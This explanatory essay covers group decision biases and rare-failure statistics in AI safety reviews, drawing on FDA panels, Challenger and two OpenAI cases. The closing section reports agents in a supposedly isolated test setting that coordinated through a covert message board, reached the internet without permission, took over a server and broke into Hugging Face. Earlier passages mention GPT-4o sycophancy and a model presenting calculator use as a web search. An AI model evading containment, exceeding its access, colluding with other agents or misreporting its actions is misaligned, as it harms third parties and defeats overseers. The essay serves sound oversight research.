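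A few changed votes can remove all visible disagreement. In Newham and Midjord's simulation of an evenly balanced question, herding raised the share of unanimous decisions from 9 to 25 percent. Experts who joined a committee temporarily were more prone to herding, with 55 percent considering earlier votes, compared with 38 percent of regular members. This is a concern for AI companies that bring in an outside specialist for a single review, because the specialist is invited for an independent view but may be especially inclined to follow the regular members.

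Chan and Markou, in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, studied the transcripts of 563 meetings held between 1999 and 2016. They also found that the share of unanimous votes fell after the change to simultaneous voting, from about 45 to 26 percent, but they argue that most of the fall came from better discussions rather than from the vote itself. Members who vote simultaneously can't rely on hearing each other's views during the vote, so they have more reason to ask for them beforehand.

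To test this, Chan and Markou used software that places words with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely the words in each transcript were spread. Discussions covered a broader range of subjects after 2007. Members also directed more of their questions to each other, and quieter members spoke relatively more. After Chan and Markou controlled for the breadth of the discussion, the direct effect of the voting rule fell by more than half and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

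If they are right, a secret vote can reduce the bias towards shared information, because members have to find out what their colleagues know before they vote. The two explanations are compatible, and the data can't separate them cleanly. Every committee changed its procedure at the same time, so there was no control group, and anything else that changed around 2007 could have contributed. But Chan and Markou got similar results when they looked only at the three years on either side of the change and when they compared meetings with the same chair.

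Chan and Markou also checked what happened to drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved. Under the old procedure, 6 of 70 later left the market for reasons of safety or effectiveness, compared with 5 of 145 under the new one. In Goizueta Business School's *Why Simultaneous Voting Makes for Good Decisions*, Chan calls decisions by simultaneous vote "more than twice as effective", but eleven withdrawals are weak evidence for such a strong claim. Newer drugs have also had less time to be withdrawn, and when Chan and Markou allowed for that, the difference was not statistically significant. There was a statistically significant fall in new boxed warnings, which are prominent safety notices on a drug's label, and this is better evidence that the committees' advice improved.

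Secret votes don't cancel the effect of who speaks first. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of an FDA panel on heart and circulation devices, found that members who spoke later were more likely to end up in the minority, whether they voted in turn or all at once. A simple cascade would produce the opposite pattern, with late voters joining the majority. Perhaps early speakers win over their colleagues during the discussion, while the last speaker has nobody left to persuade. The study included only split votes, so it couldn't detect meetings where the last speakers gave in.

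### A trial that found no herding

The drug studies compare two periods, whereas *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment. The participants were reviewers for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and were much like the people who review AI systems. They did not know that they were taking part.

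Each reviewer first read a paper alone and scored it from 1 to 6. Stelmakh and colleagues then chose 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and on which reviewers disagreed. For about half of these, chosen at random, they asked the most positive reviewer to open the online discussion and later asked the most negative one to join in. For the rest, they reversed the order. The requests weren't binding, but they worked fairly well. The most positive reviewer opened 53 percent of the discussions in the first group and 9 percent in the second.

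The conference accepted 21 percent of papers when an enthusiast spoke first and 25 percent when a critic did, the opposite of what we would expect if reviewers followed the first speaker. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.122), and the 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of starting with an enthusiast runs from 8 points fewer acceptances to 1 point more. Any benefit from an enthusiastic first speaker was therefore probably tiny. Reviewers' scores converged during the discussion by about the same amount in both groups.

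Earlier experiments had suggested the opposite. Stelmakh and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by McGuire and others, in which the first solution proposed predicted a group's decision better than members' initial opinions did. But people in that experiment chose whether to go first, and someone who chooses to speak first may also be more forceful for the rest of the meeting.

The ICML reviewers had also put their scores in writing before the discussion began, unlike the FDA committees when they voted aloud. The reviewers may have felt attached to their scores and so been harder to sway. The trial had no comparison group without written scores, so it can't show that the scores made the difference. But it suggests that a company should worry less about who opens the meeting if every member has already recorded a judgement.

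Even without herding, discussion may not help. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a 2000 study by Hofer and others in which pairs of reviewers assessed the quality of medical care. After discussion, the two members of a pair agreed more with each other, but not with other pairs who had assessed the same care. If discussion had moved the pairs towards the truth, different pairs should also have moved closer to each other.

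### Conformity, rank, polarisation and groupthink

In a cascade, the reviewer changes her mind, whereas in conformity she goes along with the others while privately believing they are wrong. Solomon Asch demonstrated conformity in a classic 1951 experiment in which people compared the lengths of lines after several actors had all given the same wrong answer. Some participants repeated the answer even though they could see it was false. A secret ballot should reveal a conformist's real opinion, but it would not help with a reviewer whom the earlier votes had persuaded.

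Deference to rank means giving an opinion extra weight because of the speaker's position. Dubrovsky and colleagues studied this in 1991 with groups that mixed students of higher and lower status. The status of the person who started a discussion affected how much they influenced the decision. Rank is a reasonable guide when it reflects relevant knowledge, but in a safety review it may reflect only responsibility for the product. A vice-president who has read no transcripts may then have more influence than the tester who read all of them.

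Group polarisation is the tendency for discussion to move a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned. In a 1969 experiment, Moscovici and Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they already liked, and Americans, whom they viewed with some suspicion. Afterwards, the students liked de Gaulle more and Americans less.

Polarisation is sometimes justified. Suppose three reviewers start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that lowers the probability of danger to 30 percent. Their combined evidence gives odds of (3/7)³, or a probability of about 7 percent, so the group should be more confident than any one member was. But if all three read the same report, they share one piece of evidence and should stay at 30 percent. A chair who sees the group grow more confident needs to ask what evidence each member relied on.

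Groupthink is the most famous of these ideas and the least well defined. The psychologist Irving Janis used the term for the tendency of close-knit groups to leave alternatives unexamined because they want unanimity. His central case was the Kennedy administration's decision to back the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. Arthur Schlesinger, a Kennedy adviser, opposed the plan in writing but said little in the decisive meetings, and later regretted not speaking up.

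Janis proposed that certain conditions, such as a cohesive group, isolation from outsiders and a leader who pushes his own view, produce symptoms of groupthink, which lead to bad decisions. In 1993 Aldag and Fuller reviewed the research and found little support for groupthink as a single syndrome. Much of the evidence came from looking back at famous disasters, where a researcher who already knows the outcome can easily find symptoms. Experiments tended to test only parts of the theory, and cohesion had no consistent effect.

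Individual parts of Janis's account may still be right. A leader who announces a preference early can do harm even in a group whose members barely know each other. Familiarity can help, since groups of acquaintances were better than groups of strangers at pooling clues that only one member had. An AI company that blames an incident on "groupthink" hasn't identified a cause. It would learn more by asking who spoke first, who stayed quiet, and whether members' private opinions differed from their votes.

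### Does seeing other people's estimates help?

In 2011 Lorenz and colleagues had people answer factual questions several times, and let some of them see the others' estimates between attempts. The estimates moved closer together and people became more confident, but the average got no closer to the truth. In 2017 Becker, Brackbill and Centola ran a similar experiment in larger groups, where each person saw the average estimate of a few neighbours in a network. The estimates again moved closer together, but the group's average became more accurate.

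When reviewers see each other's estimates, the individual estimates can become more accurate on average while the group's average does not improve. Say the true probability of a serious failure is 20 percent, and three reviewers estimate 10, 20 and 60 percent, an average of 30. If each moves halfway to that average, their estimates become 20, 25 and 45 percent. These are closer together and, on average, closer to the truth, but the group's average is still 30. The true value is now at the bottom of the range, so someone who reads only the final estimates would be too sure that the risk is above 20 percent.

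Suppose instead that the reviewer who said 20 percent is confident and keeps her estimate, while the other two move to 30. The average falls to 26.7 percent, which is more accurate. Becker and colleagues found that people who started out more accurate tended to revise less, so they pulled the others towards the truth.

They also tested centralised networks, in which everyone could see one particular person's estimate. The group moved towards that estimate, which helped only if it was a good one. If everyone watches the reviewer at 60 percent and the other two move halfway towards him, the three end at 35, 40 and 60 percent, an average of 45.

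Lorenz's participants had no central leader either, so the presence of one can't explain why the two experiments disagree. Group size, the questions asked and how strongly confidence correlated with accuracy may all have mattered. That correlation is doubtful in AI safety. People who estimate quantities with known answers often have some sense of how much they know, but a reviewer who estimates the chance of a new kind of failure seldom gets feedback on earlier estimates.

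A release decision is also closer to a yes-or-no vote than to an average. Chan and Markou quote later work on choices between two options, in which Becker and colleagues (2022) describe a "broad tendency to grow the initial majority". Social influence then helps a group if most members started out right and hurts it if most started out wrong. If only one reviewer has seen the sign of a rare failure, the initial majority will probably be wrong.

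### How exposed AI reviews are

Researchers can study the FDA's deliberations because it publishes transcripts. AI companies mostly keep theirs private, so researchers can only estimate the companies' exposure to these biases from how their reviews work.

Safety reviewers have some protection from these effects because they can consult written reports and test thresholds set in advance, as well as each other's votes. But a written summary can also influence them in the same way as the first speaker's opinion. Roy-Stang and Davies (2025) point out in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* that people remember the first and last items in a series best, and suggest giving each policymaker or board member the options in a different random order.

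Short release deadlines give reviewers more reason to rely on colleagues, because a reviewer who has had two days with a model has weaker evidence of her own than one who has had two weeks. Newham and Midjord estimate that sequential voting does particularly badly compared with simultaneous voting when members' own information is imprecise.

Reviewers who share a professional culture make more similar errors, and a secret ballot can't correct this. They may also learn from that culture to argue openly, as machine-learning researchers do in peer review. Conformity would then be less of a problem than shared blind spots.

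The default also matters, because a planned release usually goes ahead unless someone makes a case against it. In the earlier example, reviewers vote aloud and are each right 70 percent of the time. We can add this default by assuming that they vote to stop a release only if they think the model is at least 70 percent likely to be unsafe.

Under this rule, a single vote for release starts a cascade. The next reviewer may have seen a warning sign, but it merely cancels out the first opinion, which leaves her at 50 percent and short of the standard. To stop the release, two reviewers in a row have to see warning signs. If the model is in fact unsafe, the probability *R* that the group releases it is

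*R* = 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.3 × *R*),

because the first reviewer is wrongly reassured 30 percent of the time, and a warning followed by a reassurance takes the group back to where it began. This gives *R* = 0.38, compared with 0.155 when the reviewers needed only to think danger more likely than not. The stricter standard does have a benefit, since the group now blocks a safe model 11 percent of the time instead of 15.5. But nine reviewers who applied the same standard in secret, and went with the majority, would release the unsafe model only about 10 percent of the time.

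## Why rare failures go unnoticed or unreported

In the voting examples, every reviewer had some evidence that was right 70 percent of the time. A group is worse off with a rare failure, which is a harmful behaviour so infrequent that one team's tests will probably show it once or not at all. Most reviewers will have seen nothing wrong, and perhaps one will have seen something odd.

An organisation can lose the evidence of such a failure at four points:

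1. The failure never appears in testing.
2. It appears, and the person who sees it dismisses it.
3. Someone reports it, but nobody connects the report with others like it.
4. Someone connects the reports, but other considerations outweigh them in the decision.

If the evidence had an even chance of getting past each of the four points, it would influence the decision one time in 16, because the chances multiply. If a company completely fixed one point, the evidence would still influence the decision only one time in eight.

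### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each test run, and the runs are independent of each other. The probability that all *n* runs are clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would produce a clean result less than 5 percent of the time. The largest value they can't rule out therefore satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

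*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model passes n test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A team that has run 400 tests without a failure still can't exclude a failure rate of about 0.75 percent, or 1 in 134. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs, and excluding 1 in a million would take about three million.

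*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons who were reporting no deaths or no complications from keyhole operations. It limited the rule to series of more than 30 patients, because the approximation is poor for smaller numbers.

AI tests often don't meet the rule's assumptions. If a team's 400 runs are really 40 prompts repeated ten times each, and the failure depends entirely on the prompt, the team has only 40 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 7 percent. If the person or program grading the responses catches only half of the failures, the bound after 400 clean, independent runs doubles to about 1 in 67.

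The bound is also easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in later calculations, and recommends being "candid" about everything one knows. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism compounds when people combine several bounds. For example, a reviewer who checks 400 runs for ten kinds of failure and finds none might add ten bounds of 0.75 percent and report a total risk of up to 7.5 percent. But because the runs contained no failure of any kind, the 0.75 percent bound also applies to the total.

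### From thousands of tests to billions of messages

Test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while companies' models answer billions a day, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. If one prompt in a million leads to a harmful response, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the problem, but a billion prompts from users would produce about 1,000 harmful responses.

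Jones and colleagues tried to forecast failures that have not happened yet. Their method relies on variation in a model's responses. A prompt that the model refuses almost every time may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. They call the probability of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln *p*). They plot the ten highest scores in the test set against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher. The points tend to fall on a straight line, which the researchers extend to a much larger number of prompts.

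Suppose the riskiest prompt in every 100 has a 1 in 10^6 chance of producing a harmful response, and the riskiest in every 1,000 has a 1 in 10^4 chance. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third with each tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.67 at 10,000 prompts and 1.78 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then produce a harmful response about once in 60 attempts, even though a test that tried 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have found no harmful responses.

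Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, they underestimated the highest risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is. The largest simulated deployments were only about a thousand times the size of the tests, and the prompts in both came from the same source.

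Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that forecasts of a model's worst behaviour can be badly wrong if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. They took toxic prompts from real users and measured how likely a model was to begin its response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose training the model until these forecasts become accurate, which worked in small experiments, including a game in which the model has to keep a password secret.

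Testing each prompt only once also hides failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of them on a single attempt. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had complied at least once with 74 percent. Small changes in wording also had large effects. When another model rephrased one question about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent. The exact figures are a poor guide to today's much stronger models, but a company that tries each prompt once would miss the same kind of failure.

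Running every prompt 10,000 times is impractical, so Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and correct for the difference. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times more likely to give a particular harmful response, that response counts as one thousandth of a failure. This method gave similar estimates with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, but it requires access to the model's internal weights, which outside evaluators often lack. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) takes a less demanding approach, with extra runs on selected prompts that passed a brief first test.

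Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a tiny probability into larger ones. They find the most extreme responses in a sample, search nearby for worse ones, and repeat. If three such steps each keep the worst tenth, the final group represents 1 in 1,000 of the original prompts. They needed as few as 200 runs, but they tested only for overlong and repetitive answers. They also generated the prompts artificially, so the probabilities don't show how often users would see such answers.

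OpenAI tries to make its tests resemble real use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company replays past conversations with a new model to forecast its behaviour, then compares the forecast with what happens after release. A model is less likely to recognise such a test and behave differently because of it. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with almost all of the traditional tests.

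Even so, the method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In OpenAI's example, a million simulated conversations would have only about a 10 percent chance of revealing a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The accompanying paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), also reports that the method greatly underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a web search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real system, which engineers may be able to fix.

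### One oddity per team

Dividing the testing among several teams makes it harder to notice a failure even after it has appeared. Suppose a model fails on average once in 1,000 runs, and five teams each run 400 tests. Each team has a 67 percent chance of seeing no failures (0.999⁴⁰⁰) and a 27 percent chance of seeing exactly one (400 × 0.001 × 0.999³⁹⁹), which leaves a 6 percent chance of seeing more than one. Across all 2,000 runs, the same formulas give a 14 percent chance of no failures and a 27 percent chance of exactly one, which leaves a 59 percent chance of more than one.

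| Failures seen | One team, 400 runs | All five teams, 2,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 14% |
| Exactly one | 27% | 27% |
| Two or more | 6% | 59% |

The organisation has a 59 percent chance of seeing the failure at least twice, but the chance that at least one team sees it twice is only 1 − 0.9385⁵, or 27 percent. The other 32 percentage points are cases in which two or more teams see one failure each. If every team dismisses a single failure as an oddity, the organisation misses the pattern in more than half of the cases where its tests contain one.

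Each team may reasonably dismiss what it saw, since the grader could have mislabelled a response or the test software could have crashed. A careful tester might first try to reproduce the failure, but if it occurs once in 1,000 runs, 100 further runs would produce it again only about 10 percent of the time. Not seeing it again is therefore weak evidence that the original result was a grading or software error.

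The example assumes that all five teams are equally likely to trigger the failure. If it occurs only under the conditions that one team tests, at a rate of 1 in 200, that team has a 59 percent chance of seeing it at least twice. Dividing experts by subject hurts the company most when a failure occurs across several subjects, because no single team then sees enough cases of it.

### What gets lost on the way up

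A tester who takes one odd result seriously still has to report it to someone who knows about the others. The first obstacle is often a summary that reduces the results to a pass rate. If three of the five teams each saw one failure, the model passed 1,997 of 2,000 runs, or 99.85 percent. The pass rate would be the same whether the failures were spelling mistakes or leaked passwords, and few readers of a report with a dozen other tests would ask what the failures were.

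Escalation thresholds can keep rare failures from being reported at all. Many organisations tell staff to report a problem only above a certain size, so that managers don't receive too many trivial reports. Suppose each of five teams does 400 runs and reports a failure only if it occurs in at least 1 percent of them, or four times. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that any team reports the failure is about 0.4 percent.

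People also dislike reporting bad news. A tester who raises an alarm may delay a launch and annoy colleagues to prevent a harm that might never have happened. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, argue that teams have strong incentives to call risks manageable, because a higher rating can delay deployment or require more spending on controls. They add that judgements become more subjective when technical teams translate their results for executives. A transcript in which the model hid an error could become "an anomalous transcript" in the team's report and "minor anomalies" in the executive summary without anyone lying.

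Murphy and Matthews present an argument without measurements, aimed mainly at ordinary companies that use AI rather than those that build it. They would replace questions such as "how likely is an incident?" with checkable ones, such as "has anyone tested for it?" This should make ratings harder to skew, but it only helps with risks that somebody has listed.

Suppose three teams saw one failure each, and each team's representative has a 30 percent chance of mentioning it in a meeting, as in the earlier committee example. Two or more of the failures come up in only 22 percent of meetings. In the rest, the group hears about at most one failure, so nobody can connect it to another.

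### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had leaked past rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one of its booster rockets. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had been discussing damage to these seals for years.

Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes the sociologist Diane Vaughan's research on how people at NASA stopped worrying about shuttle damage that had at first concerned them. After each incident, engineers worked out what had gone wrong and fixed it, for instance with heat-resistant putty. The shuttle kept returning safely, so NASA came to see the problem as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the process by which departures from a safety standard become normal in an organisation.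 Each review compared new damage with the damage the previous review had accepted, so the standard slipped without anyone deciding to lower it.

Those safe returns proved little about the risk. Before Challenger, seven flights had come back with damaged O-rings in joints of this type. The rule of three puts the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/*n* after *n* trials without a failure. Seven flights are too few for that approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 35 percent. Even if every damaged flight had faced the same danger, the record could not rule out a one-in-three chance that the next would end in disaster.

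On the evening before the Challenger launch, Thiokol and two NASA centres held a three-hour teleconference about the forecast temperature of 31°F (about −1°C). No shuttle had launched below 53°F. The participants looked at a chart of the seven flights with O-ring damage and concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect. The coldest flight had the most damaged O-rings, but one of the warmest had two, so the points formed a rough U shape.

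The chart omitted the flights without damage because they seemed to provide no information about temperature. In *Challenger*, Cherry reprints this chart and a complete one from Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989). All the undamaged flights had taken off in warmer weather. Of the 23 earlier launches with usable data, the four coldest all had damage, compared with three of the other 19. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include the four coldest was about 1 in 250.

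Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley then used logistic regression, which models the log odds of damage as a linear function of temperature, to estimate the risk of damage, and assessed how likely damage was to lead to disaster. They estimated that a launch at 31°F had at least a 13 percent probability of catastrophic joint failure. Waiting until the temperature reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 percent.

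These numbers should be treated with some caution because they are extrapolated to 22 degrees below the coldest earlier launch, and the statisticians already knew the outcome. But hindsight is less of a problem than usual because the engineers had raised the subject of temperature themselves before the launch, and the flight records were available then.

Accounts differ on how much the engineers were to blame. Edward Tufte, a writer on data display, argued that they had the information they needed and failed to show it clearly. *Representation and Misrepresentation* defends the engineers and accuses Tufte of presuming facts he had not established. Columbia Magazine's account of Vaughan's work also describes them as lacking data that would persuade NASA's managers. A complete chart would have strengthened their case, but some of them argued it without one. Thiokol first recommended in writing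 against launching below 53°F, and the engineer Roger Boisjoly insisted that temperature mattered. Thiokol's management then reversed the recommendation, telling NASA that the temperature data were "not conclusive".

The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the officials who gave final approval did not know about the recent O-ring problems, Thiokol's first recommendation, or its engineers' continuing opposition. It thought they would have been "highly unlikely" to approve the launch if they had known all the facts. It also found that, as the problems grew, NASA minimised them in management briefings and reports. PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary of Vaughan's book, adds that knowledge was scattered among separate parts of the organisation, which tended to be secretive.

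Nobody had seen a seal fail completely, but damage to the seals in flight had given warning. Reviewers accepted the damage as normal, the chart obscured its connection with cold, and when engineers made that connection on other grounds, their managers overruled them.

### When other considerations win

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley thought the key question the night before the Challenger launch was what would have counted as proof that launching was unsafe. Even a perfect analysis would have put the risk of joint failure at about 13 percent. A manager who required proof of danger could have launched at that risk, while one who required proof of safety would have waited for warmer weather.

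NASA also distrusted the kind of statistical analysis that could have estimated the probability of failure. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quotes NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying, "Statistics don't count for anything". Without an estimated probability, an engineer's concern is easy to set aside in favour of a schedule with specific launch dates.

Reviewers of an AI system can let a large number of clean runs outweigh a few failures. Suppose a reviewer has collected all three failures from the 2,000 runs and wants to know whether the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or a more tolerable 1 in 100,000. Each failure is 100 times more probable at the higher rate, so together the three multiply the odds in favour of that rate by a million. The 1,997 clean runs reduce those odds by a factor of only about seven, because nearly all runs would be clean at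 either rate. A reviewer who gives every run equal weight would wrongly treat the clean runs as the stronger evidence.

This calculation assumes the failures are real. If the same bug in the grading software could have produced all three, they are much weaker evidence, and somebody should read the transcripts before drawing conclusions. A group can also accept that a failure is real and still reasonably release the model, for example if the harm is slight or another safeguard would stop it. But at ten million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 means 10,000 failures a day, so the safeguard would have to be very reliable.

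### The cost of too many alarms

If every team reported every oddity, the people reading the reports would receive many false alarms and learn to ignore them. Past a certain point, a company that asks for more reports will notice fewer real failures.

Suppose the five teams' grading software wrongly flags 1 in 200 harmless runs. Their 2,000 runs then produce about ten false alarms alongside an average of two genuine failures. If reviewers examine every flag carefully, they have a 59 percent chance of finding at least two genuine failures. If they grow tired and examine only half of the flags, chosen roughly at random, the chance falls to 26 percent, and if they examine only a quarter, it falls to 9 percent.

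Under the strict practice, a team reports only a failure it has seen twice. Few false alarms get through, because random errors seldom repeat in the same form, and the company still has a 27 percent chance of learning about the pattern. The open policy is therefore better only if reviewers keep reading at least half of the reports they receive. A company that lowers its reporting threshold without giving anyone time to read the extra reports could easily end up worse off.

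*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation*, which draws on a study of the shuttle's heat-shield tiles, presents a framework for optimising warning thresholds. In the simplest calculation of this kind, an investigation is worthwhile if the probability that the signal is real, multiplied by the loss the investigation would prevent, exceeds its cost. If an investigation costs $20,000 and would prevent a loss of $10 million, it is worthwhile when the signal has more than a 0.2 percent chance of being real. By that standard, almost any serious unexplained failure should be investigated. However, the calculation omits the demands on reviewers' attention, and each false alarm leaves them less patient with the next report.

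## Two cases at OpenAI: the GPT-4o update and the 2026 agent incident

OpenAI has described two occasions when its staff noticed something wrong before a model caused trouble. In April 2025, testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o. The people who decided to release it knew of these doubts but gave them too little weight. In the early summer of 2026, about six weeks before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, staff saw agents behaving in ways nobody had intended, but the warnings seem not to have reached the right people.

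### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users and flattered them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

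Before the release, reviewers had generally good results from automated tests of the model's behaviour. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users, and people seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one felt slightly off.

None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't yet part of the release process. The testers didn't name sycophancy either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

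OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later described this as "the wrong call".

The decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts, so this was not a pure hidden profile. But some of the facts that would have explained those doubts may have been scattered across the company. The update included a new training signal that used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

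Someone who knew about the new signal, the earlier worries about sycophancy and the testers' unease might have connected them. OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone knew about all three, so it's unclear whether the reviewers lacked a fact or failed to connect the facts they had.

### Why good results outweighed the testers' doubts

People often like a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic update was likely to do well in a trial with users. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on thumbs-up ratings, then judged it in the trial partly by the same kind of rating. The trial was therefore weak evidence about whether the model had become too sycophantic.

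Suppose that one update in ten has a serious behaviour problem, so the odds are 1/9, and that testers are four times as likely to feel uneasy about an update that has one. Their unease raises the odds to 4/9, or a probability of 31 percent. Now suppose the reviewers treat the automated tests and the user trial as two reassuring results, each with a likelihood ratio of 1/2, although neither could have detected the problem. The odds become

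4/9 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/9,

which is where they started. The reviewers in this example take the testers' opinion seriously and still end up as confident as if the testers had said nothing.

Reviewers missed the sycophancy because they weren't measuring it, so more tests of the same kind would not have helped. A larger test might catch rare failures, but sycophancy was common enough in the new version for OpenAI to recognise it after two days of ordinary use.

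The review rules also put the testers at a disadvantage. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI used tests for other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track overall progress than to block a launch directly. A tester who disliked the model's personality could say so, but OpenAI had no formal standard for how much doubt should stop a release.

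This explanation fits the published account better than shared-information bias does. OpenAI mentions no deadline and does not say who spoke first or whether the testers recorded their opinions separately, so readers cannot tell whether time pressure or herding contributed. Incentives probably contributed, at least mildly, since the company chose the version that users seemed to prefer.

Hindsight may make the testers' warning look stronger than it was. By then OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o, and it doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine. If they felt uneasy about every update, their unease would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and reviewers could learn nothing from it. But hindsight can't fully explain why the warning looks strong, because OpenAI says it considered the testers' doubts before the launch.

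OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release. These changes address the main mistake, although the company did not say how strong a tester's doubts must be to block a launch or who would judge them.

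### What staff saw before the attack on Hugging Face

In August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on that year's incident. The agents involved were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. From May onwards, agents in training and testing left each other notes on a shared server, and the notes grew into an improvised message board. The table shows what staff learned and what they did about it.

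| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw cases of forbidden internet access | OpenAI does not say whether the team told anyone |
| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to a cybersecurity test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
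| 5–6 July | After the server failed, responders found signs of an administrator-level takeover | They took the server offline, blocked the weaknesses they had found and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | No new finding reported | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the incident affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to Hugging Face credentials that the agents had collected | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

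Agents reached the internet again on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet the internal team had seen a message board in May, and responders had identified one in June. This is the clearest example of unshared information in either case, because other people in the company already had evidence the leaders lacked.

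The missing fact could have changed the decision to restart. A leader who thinks something has exploited a weakness in a server can reasonably fix the weakness and carry on. But if she knows that agents have been getting around their restrictions since May and telling each other how, she has reason to expect them to find another way out. Soon after the restart, agents built a new message board on the rebuilt server. According to OpenAI, some of them used a model it had trained while the earlier message board and the unintended internet access were available.

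As with the three reviewers who each knew of one warning sign, someone who had all the reports from May, June and July would have had more reason to stop the tests than someone who had only one. But the reports should count for less than three independent warnings because they overlapped. The May team and the June responders both saw agents using a message board.

OpenAI and Hugging Face also had separate pieces of the evidence for several days. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it had not connected the break-in with its own agents. On 20 July it told Hugging Face about the credentials its responders had found. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and had found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Within a day of the two companies sharing their findings, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably involved.

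### Unclear responsibility

It is unclear whether shared-information bias contributed, because OpenAI doesn't describe any meeting where the May team, the June responders and the leaders discussed the agents together. The leaders may have asked and received an incomplete answer, or nobody may have thought to tell them. Either would leave them without the evidence, but only the first would resemble the failures in the hidden-profile experiments.

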